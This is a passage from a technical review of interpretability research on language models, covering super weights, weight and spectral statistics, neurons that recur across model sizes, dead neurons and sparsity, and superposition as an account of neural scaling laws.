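| Pythia | 70M–6.9B | Query, key and value, stored together | Weibull β | 1.05–1.18 | 1.20 |
| OLMo 1 and 2 | 7B | Query and key | Weibull β | 0.76–0.99 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 7B–14B | Query and key | Weibull β | 1.10–1.16 | 1.20 |

The weight statistics show no consistent trend with model size. The average ν rises from 5.9 to 10.1 between the two BLOOM models, but falls from 9.5 to 6.7 between OPT-125M and OPT-1B. In Pythia, the combined attention matrix is furthest from Gaussian in the smallest model. But that model also had the highest learning rate, and Ding found that β roughly tracks the product of learning rate, weight decay and number of training steps. The apparent effect of size may therefore come from these settings.

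The results for Mistral-7B conflict. Dotzel and colleagues fitted a Student's t distribution to its weights and estimated ν at 1.7. Even a t distribution with ν = 2, which has lighter tails, would have a β of about 1.05 under Ding's method. But Ding found a nearly Gaussian β in Mistral's MLP matrices and at least 1.10 in its query and key matrices. Leaving out the extremes does not explain the difference, because a t distribution with such a low ν also differs from a Gaussian near its centre. At least one of the fits must describe Mistral poorly, and anyone could check which by using the released weights.

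Models with nearly the same shape can have weights of very different sizes. Averaged over the MLP and attention-output matrices, λ ranged from 0.0026 in Mistral-7B to 0.0225 in Qwen3-8B. During training, the λ of Pythia's attention-output matrices grew by 43% to 678%, depending on the model, while β stayed close to its starting value. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the angles between its rows, so these changes of scale are not evidence about overlap.

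Ding found a different kind of departure in the Qwen models. In all seven that he examined with 3 billion parameters or more, the early MLP matrices contained an extra group of very small weights, which the four 1.5-billion-parameter versions lacked. The histogram showed this group but not its source, so he looked at the rows and columns in one of the affected blocks and traced much of the group to particular neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were all small.

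### Single weights that ruin a model

Even when most of a matrix is nearly Gaussian, a few entries can be far larger than the rest. Ding divided the largest weight magnitude in each block by the 99th percentile. In a Gaussian block the ratio would be about 2. In the eight models he could examine block by block, the median ratio ranged from 6.6 in Pythia-160M to 27.7 in OLMo-1-7B, where one block reached 107. These outliers develop during training. Pythia-70M had none at the first step but a clear one by step 5,000.

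Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude. They located such weights, which they call "super weights", by running the model once and looking for huge spikes in the activations. Super weights are in the matrix that carries the MLP's output back to the residual stream, and they help create the massive activations described in the previous section.

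Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
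|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

In five other models, removing two weights had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not every language model suffers this damage. But in these models they chose the weights by size and didn't look for activation spikes, so they may have removed the wrong ones. One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, whose close predecessor, Llama 3 8B, does have super weights.

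In this comparison, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B is harmless, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. The important positions also seem to depend on the model rather than on the particular text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports a similar result for neurons. Masking three to ten of them was enough to destroy a model's language ability. Almost all the critical components were in the same MLP output matrices, mostly in the outer layers.

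If a weight helps produce a constant that the rest of the model relies on, removing it disrupts every prediction, whatever the text is about. The large effect does not show that the weight stores a thousand times as much as another.

A matrix's kurtosis might not reveal such a weight either. A typical MLP matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 45 million entries. If one entry lies 50 standard deviations from zero and the rest are Gaussian, that entry raises the kurtosis by only about 0.14. Slight differences in scale between rows could easily have a larger effect.

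### Heavy tails in the spectrum

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular axes. They depend on how the matrix's entries are arranged, which a histogram of the entries doesn't show.

Random matrices provide a baseline. If a matrix W has r rows and c columns, with r at least as large as c, and independent entries with variance σ², the eigenvalues of WᵀW/r are the squared singular values divided by r. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that in a large matrix nearly all of them lie between

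σ²(1 − √(c/r))² and σ²(1 + √(c/r))².

For a matrix with 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, these limits are 0.25σ² and 2.25σ². Eigenvalues well above the upper limit are evidence of structure that independent entries of ordinary size would not produce.

GPT-2 medium's weight matrices do not follow this law, even though their histograms look Gaussian. Each matrix's singular values, ranked from largest to smallest, decline roughly as a power of their rank and then drop steeply at the end. The covariances between tokens in the Pile, and between residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small, also follow power laws. The power law in the weights may therefore come from the text, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare.

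Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory on such departures, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They proposed that training gradually creates correlations throughout a matrix, which give the eigenvalues a long tail. They fit the density of the large eigenvalues with

p(x) ∝ x^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, one in ten tail eigenvalues is more than ten times the value at which the tail begins, compared with one in a thousand with α = 4. Martin, Mahoney and colleagues used measures such as α to predict the quality of trained networks without any test data. Martin and Mahoney later found that measures of tail shape and measures of overall size each succeed on different groups of models, so α alone does not rank models reliably.

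AlphaDecay, a 2025 training method, uses the same theory to set weight decay separately for different parts of a transformer. It applies less decay to parts whose spectra have heavier tails, on the view that these parts have learned more.

A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having heavy-tailed entries. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and Gaussian entries of variance 1 has a largest singular value of about 128. Adding 0.3125 or −0.3125 to every entry, in a pattern that is the same in every row, raises that value to about 1,280 but lowers the kurtosis of the entries only from 3 to 2.98. A single entry 50 standard deviations from zero in the original matrix would leave the largest singular value at about 128, so a super weight might not show up in the spectrum either.

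### Which tokens does a neuron affect?

We can compute a neuron's direct effect on the model's predictions from the weights alone. Let w be the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream and U the output head. The product wU has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, giving how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. This excludes any effect through later layers.

The kurtosis of these entries is the neuron's vocabulary kurtosis. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of 50 tokens out of 128,000 by 10, while its effects on the other tokens follow a Gaussian with variance 1. Its vocabulary kurtosis is then about 6.4, compared with 3 if it had no preferred tokens.

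Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose that high vocabulary kurtosis is a sign that a neuron has a single meaning. They tested this on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had linked to individual concepts. The median vocabulary kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. This test is partly circular, because the concept neurons were notable for the clear lists of tokens they promote. But removing them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts.

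Most neurons have no such clear list. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to break these neurons into parts. For a neuron's weight vector w, it works as follows.

1. Search for a rotated copy v of the vector that minimises −λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards an effect on few tokens, and the rest of the expression keeps v close to the original.
2. Record v as one "vocabulary channel" of the neuron.
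3. Mask the tokens that v affects most, so that the next search has to find others.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

A search that rewards high kurtosis will find vectors with high kurtosis, so the channels mean little until their effects on the model's behaviour are known. Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B, using the neurons' input weights, which determine when a neuron is active. They had a language model describe each channel, then checked whether texts that fit the description activated the neuron more than other texts did. In a second test, a language model read a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five. For comparison, they used the entries of existing sparse autoencoders that aligned best with the neuron's weights.

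| Test | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoder entries | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of channels whose description predicts activity | 0.46–0.71 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Share of texts matched to the right description | 0.49–0.60 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in every layer, although the autoencoders' purpose was to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to split neurons into parts. The channels also led to better descriptions of whole neurons. A language model preferred these descriptions to the best activation-based ones in 63–69% of comparisons on texts that activated a Llama neuron fairly strongly but were not among its top 100.

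Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the neurons' output weights and had the model generate words from the altered vector. Tokens associated with the removed channel became 87–90% less frequent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens slightly more frequent on average, though results varied widely. This suggests that the channels are separable, but some of the drop is unavoidable because removing a channel removes the part of the vector that favours its tokens.

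The results do not show how many features a neuron has, because Avrahamy and colleagues set the number of searches at 50, and a concept with many tokens may take up several channels. Features that do not favour particular tokens would be hard to find this way. The researchers focused on layers where the weights align well with the vocabulary. When they tried the method across early, middle and late layers, it always beat the random baseline, with the largest gains in the middle and late layers.

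### Overlap depends on where the entries are

Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which a histogram of matrix entries cannot show. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same histogram as a matrix whose columns are both (1, 0), because each contains two ones and two zeros. But the columns are perpendicular in the first matrix and identical in the second, and this difference appears in the singular values, which are 1 and 1 for the first and √2 and 0 for the second.

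Shuffling the entries of a large trained matrix would ruin what it computes but leave the histogram of those entries unchanged. Rotating the residual stream and undoing the rotation in all the weights that read from it could change the histogram without changing what the model computes.

| Quantity | After shuffling a matrix's entries | After rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of entries | Unchanged | Changes |
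| Singular values | Change | Unchanged |
| Vocabulary kurtosis of a neuron | Changes | Unchanged |
| Overlaps between neurons' output vectors | Change | Unchanged |

Both nearly Gaussian and heavy-tailed entries are therefore compatible with any amount of superposition. Ding similarly warns that two matrices with the same distribution of entries can implement different functions.

Singular values are more informative because they determine the total amount of overlap. The squared inner products of a set of vectors add up to the sum of the fourth powers of their matrix's singular values, an identity used to derive the Welch bound. Suppose 16,384 neurons write vectors of length one into 4,096 dimensions. If the vectors use all dimensions equally, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.014. If a single axis accounts for a tenth of the total squared length, the typical overlap is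 about 0.10. A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore means that the vectors overlap more than they must to fit in the available dimensions.

But that total does not show which vectors overlap, or whether the overlap does any harm. The extra overlap in this example could come from a component that all the neurons share, which later layers might ignore. Two neurons may also point the same way because they write the same feature, in which case their overlap is not interference. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the vectors represent. The weights of an MLP block don't come with labels, but each row or column of an output head corresponds to a known token.

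## How do neurons change as models grow?

The weight statistics in the previous section showed no consistent trend with model size, but the behaviour of neurons does change with size. Features could share neurons less or more as models grow. A larger model has more neurons, so more features can have a neuron of their own. But it also learns more rare features, which may have to share neurons.

In the solution that Scherlis and colleagues derived, adding dimensions lowers both the importance a feature needs to get its own dimension and the importance it needs to share one. Some features that used to share then get their own dimension, while some that the network used to drop begin to share. An average over all neurons could hide both changes.

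### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison of neurons across model sizes uses models from one family, trained on the same data, and matches layers by relative depth. The sixth layer is halfway through a 12-layer model but an eighth of the way through a 48-layer one.

Comparing models from different families makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. *BitSparse* (2026), a study of how to store activations in less memory, reports that about 82% of the MLP activations were zero in a transformer with 162 million parameters, and about 93% in Nemotron-H-8B. But Nemotron-H also contains Mamba blocks, which move information between tokens differently from attention, so the gap could come from the architecture instead of the size.

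Even within a family, one model may differ from the rest. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that the 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception to nearly every pattern they saw in the other sizes. Unlike the others, it normalises the residual stream after each block rather than before.

The largest possible kurtosis of a token's activation vector grows with width, as explained in the section on outliers, so higher kurtosis in a wider model could reflect width alone.

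### Neurons that recur at every size

Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. They ran each pair on about 10 million tokens from the Pile and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They called two neurons "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's closest match.

Dravid and colleagues studied models from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law in the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the families. At those exponents, a 50-fold increase in total neurons gives about 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. The pattern was similar when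 a neuron had to match in three families.

The number of matches does not grow merely because larger models offer more candidates. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number showed no systematic trend with network size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

A stricter rule may give a different result. The rule for Rosetta neurons sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can match as long as neither has a better partner. *Universal Neurons* counted only neurons whose correlations were well above a baseline, and found about 1,530 in GPT-2 small but 1,253 in the larger GPT-2 medium, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Dravid and colleagues checked that looser rules also gave exponents below 1, but setting a minimum correlation would be a more useful test.

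### The isolation score

To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues returned to the model in which a neuron is a weighted sum of features, each with variance 1. They measure how well one neuron isolates feature i by

Wᵢ² / (σ² + Σ Wⱼ²), summed over all j ≠ i,

where σ² is a fixed amount of noise. The numerator is the variance that feature i supplies, and the denominator is the rest of the neuron's variance. The feature's isolation score sᵢ is the highest value that any neuron achieves.

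A feature's score on a neuron is 1 if it supplies half of the neuron's variance, 9 if it supplies 90%, and 0.11 if it supplies 10%. Only one feature can supply more than half of a neuron's variance, so no two features with scores above 1 have the same best neuron. High scores also make matches across models more likely, because the correlation between two neurons that carry the same feature rises with the feature's share of their variance.

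The network then has to divide a limited amount of isolation among its features. For a feature with importance vᵢ and score sᵢ, Dravid and colleagues set the benefit of isolation at vᵢ log(1 + sᵢ). They derive this by treating the feature and the noise as Gaussian. Under that assumption, reading the feature from its best neuron leaves a fraction 1/(1 + sᵢ) of its variance unexplained. Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the unexplained fraction, but halving it again requires a score of 3, and a third halving requires a score of 7.

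The scores can add up to at most a fixed multiple of m, the number of neurons, because the model limits the total variance of the activations. Importance falls with rank as i^(−γ), where γ is greater than 1. The best solution equalises vᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) across all features with a positive score, which gives

sᵢ = (i₀/i)^γ − 1 for features ranked above i₀, and sᵢ = 0 for the rest.

The limit i₀ grows like m^(1/γ), so the number of well-isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to γ of about 2 to 1.4.

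The table gives the solution for γ = 2 when the scores add up to m. A score of 3 means the feature supplies three-quarters of its best neuron's variance.

| Neurons | Features with a positive score | Features with a score of at least 3 | These as a share of neurons | Score of the tenth feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78 | 39 | 0.39% | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 780 | 390 | 0.039% | 6,088 |

When a model has a hundred times as many neurons, ten times as many features are well isolated. Features that were already well isolated become much cleaner, while the average score of the remaining features falls towards zero. Dravid and colleagues call this growing separation the Neuron Polarization Effect.

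The slow growth depends on scores having no upper limit. In this example, the most important feature takes about 61% of all the isolation at both sizes. If no score could exceed 9, about 12% of the neurons would have a feature with a score of at least 3, whatever the size of the model. The model caps the total variance across neurons but not the variance of any one neuron. A cap on each neuron would change the prediction from slow growth to proportional growth. The solution by Scherlis and colleagues also predicts proportional growth, because it allows no feature more than one dimension.

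Nobody has measured isolation scores in a trained language model, because doing so requires knowing the model's features. Dravid and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons, and their matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents. But they built the predicted scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulation tests whether matching can detect such scores, not whether training produces them.

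### Do recurring neurons become more selective?

Dravid and colleagues used vocabulary kurtosis as a substitute for the isolation score. Vocabulary kurtosis is high when a neuron's output strongly affects only a few tokens. In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of the Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same separation.

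Part of the rise could come from width. Suppose a neuron's output vector points exactly along one token's direction, and the directions of the other 49,999 tokens are random. Its overlap with each of those is about 1/√m, where m is now the width of the residual stream. At a width of 768, as in Pythia-160M, the excess kurtosis of its overlaps with all 50,000 tokens is about 11. At 5,120, as in Pythia-12B, it is about 430, although the neuron is no more selective.

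Real token directions are not random, so the size of this effect in Pythia is unknown. One could estimate it by computing the same kurtosis for the token directions themselves at each model size. The effect weakens the claim that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, but it cannot explain why they score higher than other neurons in the same model.

Dravid and colleagues also collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens they searched, and mathematics about 3%. In both Pythia and Qwen2.5, the share of code and mathematics among these top passages rose with model size, while randomly chosen other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so extra exposure to code cannot explain the increase in that family.

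Dravid and colleagues used the activations of one Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a dataset covering six programming languages. They scored the selection by F1, which is 1 when it contains every correct item and no wrong ones. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a random selection, even though its strongest activations were also on JavaScript. The difference is striking, but it comes from only two hand-picked neurons.

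Dravid and colleagues found similar growth in several families of image models, but not in DINOv3, whose training method constrains its intermediate activations. They suspect this constraint changes how features are arranged across neurons.

### Shared neurons early, dedicated neurons later

While vocabulary kurtosis describes what a neuron writes, probes can test which features its activations carry. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe was limited to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to one. A feature that can be detected from a single neuron may have its own neuron, while one that requires several may be spread over them.

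Gurnee and colleagues looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word alone. They found many that distinguished one compound almost perfectly from similar phrases. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. In Pythia-1B, summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because there were few other phrases that all three responded to.

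Compound words are well suited to sharing neurons because there are far too many of them for each to have its own, and their features never occur together, since only one two-token sequence can end at any given position. In an idealised version of this scheme, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that this combination was most common in the first quarter of the MLP layers. This evidence is indirect, since other functions might need the same combination.

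Other features seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Some neurons responded almost only to French text, some to code in the language Go and some to patent documents. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000, the loss rose by only 0.2%. A neuron in a larger model can therefore be just as specific but affect the loss much less, perhaps because other neurons carry similar information.

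On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the features differed:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- Some of the simplest properties of text needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Larger models learn more rare features, some of which get a neuron only once the model is large enough. Larger models can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphatic online comments. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

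The number of neurons a probe needs is hard to interpret. A probe for athletes might need several neurons because the feature is in superposition or because each sport has its own neuron. The comparison also somewhat favours larger models, because Gurnee and colleagues report the best layer for each model, and larger models have more layers and neurons to choose from.

### Neurons that never fire

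Voita and colleagues found that many neurons go unused in the larger OPT models, which suggests that larger models are not short of neurons everywhere. The OPT models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons, and their live neurons were active less often. Both patterns appeared only in the first half of the network.

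Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mainly with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active nearly every time one of at most five tokens appeared, and almost never otherwise. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, more than any smaller model, but they made up only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most of these neurons detected variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", so they respond to the form of a word and not necessarily to its meaning.

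Some "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) avoids this problem by using small transformers with only 3,125 possible inputs, so every input can be tested. Larger models activated a smaller proportion of their neurons in this setting too. But the set of inputs stayed the same size as the models grew, whereas the number of useful features in ordinary text may increase with model size.

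The results for early layers seem to conflict, since Gurnee and colleagues found the most sharing in the same part of the network where Voita and colleagues found unused neurons. Both could hold if single words have their own neurons while the much more numerous phrases share neurons. That would not explain why a network short of neurons leaves some unused. One possible cause is that a ReLU neuron that is zero on every input receives no gradient, so training may be unable to bring it back into use. Pythia's smoother activation function does not cut off the gradient so completely, so the results may differ because the model families do.

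### How many neurons does an input need?

Most recent language models don't use ReLU, so few of their activations are exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) therefore measures how many small activations a model can do without. The method keeps the largest entries of an activation vector until they account for a chosen share of the total magnitude, then sets the rest to zero. For example, with entries of 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a share of 90%, it keeps the first three and sets the other two, or 40% of the entries, to zero.

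Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the highest proportion of entries they can remove while the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tests. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. They attribute exceptions to this trend to families, particularly Qwen2.5, whose width and depth do not grow in step. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tests.

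A wider layer can have a higher proportion of zeros and still have more active neurons. If a layer activates 1,000 of its 10,000 neurons for an input, and a layer twice as wide activates 1,500 of its 20,000, sparsity rises from 90% to 92.5% while the number of active neurons rises by half. Neither number measures how many features each active neuron carries. Neuron activity can be sparse whether each feature has its own neuron or features share small groups of neurons.

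### Larger dictionaries for larger models

Researchers could in principle use sparse autoencoders to count a model's features directly. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. Larger models probably do have more features, but this result is weak evidence for that.

A larger model's activation vectors usually have more dimensions, which makes them harder to reconstruct even if they contain no features. For example, if a dictionary of random directions can use only one entry per vector, explaining half the variance of Gaussian noise takes roughly 130 entries in 10 dimensions but roughly 6,000 in 20. Real activations are much more structured than noise, but some of the extra dictionary size that larger models need could have the same cause.

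Autoencoder training is another possible cause. Nearly two-thirds of the entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, and if large autoencoders train less efficiently, they need more entries for the same result. As a baseline, one could train autoencoders on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as each model's activations, then check whether the number of entries needed grows more with model size for the real activations than for the Gaussian vectors.

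### Trends in several families and in one

| Change as models grow | Language-model families | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta neurons increase in number but shrink as a share of all neurons | Pythia, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 | The matching rule sets no minimum correlation |
| Vocabulary kurtosis rises for Rosetta neurons and stays near zero for others | Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | It can rise with width alone |
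| Rosetta neurons respond more to code and mathematics | Pythia, Qwen2.5 | It depends on the 20 strongest activations |
| Models tolerate removing a larger share of small activations | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | It does not show how many features a neuron carries |
| More neurons never fire, and more detect single tokens | OPT, except the 350-million-parameter model | ReLU may be responsible |
| Some features gain their own neurons, while others split or stay the same | Pythia | Probes cannot always tell splitting from sharing |

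The trends that hold across several model families are mostly about which neurons recur and how many neurons an input needs. The most direct evidence on whether features share neurons comes only from Pythia, and the evidence on unused neurons comes mainly from OPT. Both families are public, so researchers could run the compound-word probes on OPT's early layers. If phrases share neurons there even though most of the layer's neurons are unused, a shortage of neurons cannot be the only reason for sharing.

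## Does feature sharing explain why wider models have lower loss?

Neurons change in several different ways as models grow, but the loss follows a much simpler pattern. A neural scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its size, its training data or its training computation increases. For model size, the usual form is

L = A/Nᵃ + L₀,

where N is the number of parameters, and A, a and L₀ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because both "cats" and "dogs" are reasonable ways to continue "I like". The rest is the reducible loss. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, the exponent a is about 0.35, so doubling the number of parameters removes about 22% of the reducible loss.

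Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs, but nobody has settled why loss falls as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important part of the reason. On their account, a wider model has more dimensions for its features, so the features interfere less, which lowers the loss. They support this with a toy model, a geometric argument and measurements on four families of language models.

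### Setting the amount of superposition

The toy model is the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with d features and m dimensions. Liu and colleagues made some features more common than others. In most of their experiments, the probability that feature i is active is

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α.

With α = 1, the tenth feature is active a tenth as often as the first, and with α = 2, a hundredth as often. The values of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and by default an average of one feature is active at a time.

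In the original experiments, the data determined how many features shared directions. Liu and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to change the amount of sharing without changing the data. Positive weight decay shrinks every feature direction a little at each training step, so directions that bring too little benefit disappear. They also used negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every direction towards 1.

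After training, the lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than ½. With enough positive weight decay, a network represented roughly m features, which they call weak superposition. With negative weight decay, it represented nearly all of them, which they call strong superposition. Weight decay had this effect for every value of α they tried, from 0 to 2. At the same width, the networks with strong superposition had lower loss.

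### The loss from dropped features

Suppose that a network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and always outputs zero for the others. Whenever a dropped feature is active, it adds the square of its value to the loss, which averages 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over i = m + 1, …, d.

If α is above 1 and d is much larger than m, this sum is proportional to m^(1−α), so the loss falls with width as a power law with exponent α − 1. For α = 1.2, doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. In the trained networks closest to this ideal, Liu and colleagues measured exponents close to α − 1.

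Under weak superposition, the loss follows a power law only because the feature frequencies do. When Liu and colleagues made the frequencies fall exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss no longer followed a power law.

### The loss from overlapping features

Under strong superposition the model represents every feature, so the error comes mostly from interference. If only feature j is active, with value 1, the squared error on another feature i is (wᵢ·wⱼ)². When the feature directions are spread about evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, close to the minimum that the Welch bound allows.

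Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 halves the average squared overlap, from about 0.001 to about 0.0005. The number of features stays the same, so the total error halves too. The bias and the ReLU remove some of the interference, but Liu and colleagues argue that the best bias shrinks along with the overlaps, so the exponent stays at 1.

They tested this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The fitted exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. The last two fits left out the narrowest networks, where the loss did not yet follow a power law.

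The next table gives the share of the loss that remains when the width doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The weak-superposition figures follow from the sum above, and the strong-superposition figures follow from the exponents that Liu and colleagues observed.

| Frequency exponent α | Weak, 50,000 features | Weak, with d far larger still | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 82% | Close to 100% | 50% |
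| 1.2 | 76% | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 49% | 50% | 25% |

### Steep frequencies break the 1/m rule

The 25% in the last row shows that the loss does not always fall as 1/m under strong superposition. In m dimensions, at most m(m + 1)/2 directions can be arranged so that every pair meets at the same angle, which limits how many features can keep their overlaps close to the minimum. In the toy networks, up to about m²/2 of the more frequent features had directions longer than 1 and small overlaps, while the rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps.

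If the crowded features cause most of the loss, it is proportional to their total frequency:

Σ pᵢ over i > m²/2, which is proportional to m^(−2(α−1)).

Liu and colleagues found that the measured exponent was close to 1 or to 2(α − 1), whichever was larger. The 1/m rule therefore holds up to about α = 1.5, and above that the loss falls faster.

This pattern is hard to explain because when two terms add up, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates, which should give the *smaller* exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the loss towards whichever group lets it fall faster, but they present the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the change occurs. They also trained networks wide enough for every feature to have small overlaps. In these networks, the exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5 and rose above 1 for larger α, though by less than the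 rule predicts.

### The test on four model families

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a feature and the token's row in the output head as that feature's direction. They measured models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

No model had a row of length near zero, so none had dropped a token. Since the vocabulary has many more tokens than the models have dimensions, the rows must overlap, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition. The definition in the first section also requires that a decoder can recover each feature, which row lengths do not test. But to predict a token, a model must be able to raise that token's score above the others, so recovery is plausible here.

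Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent α close to 1 in all four text collections tested. At that value, loss would fall slowly with width if models dropped features, whereas if features overlap, the reducible loss should halve each time width doubles.

The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though Liu and colleagues call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. Random rows would also give 1/m, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Some overlap is also harmless, because a component shared by all the rows raises their overlaps but adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

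Liu and colleagues argue that width affects the loss of language models in the same way as it affects the toy model's loss, although only the toy model minimises squared error. They assume that the final residual-stream vector points exactly along the correct token's row, and expand the loss for small overlaps. The part of the loss that depends on width is then proportional to the squared overlaps, provided that the length of the rows doesn't change with width, and it hardly changes in the four families.

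They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^b + L′.

The fit used one constant C and one exponent b for all models, and a separate L′ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, for a total of 18 parameters. The fitted b was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the part of the loss that depends on size to about 53% of its previous value.

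They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, whose number of parameters grows as m^2.52 and whose loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35 (2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88). Both exponents are much closer to 1 than to the values weak superposition predicts for α near 1, but both are about two standard errors below 1.

### Tokens are only some of the features

A language model also represents many features that are not tokens, such as "this text is French" or "this code divides by zero", and their frequencies may follow a different pattern than token frequencies. Liu and colleagues describe their choice as a simple mapping, and it is a natural one for the output head, which has to distinguish between tokens.

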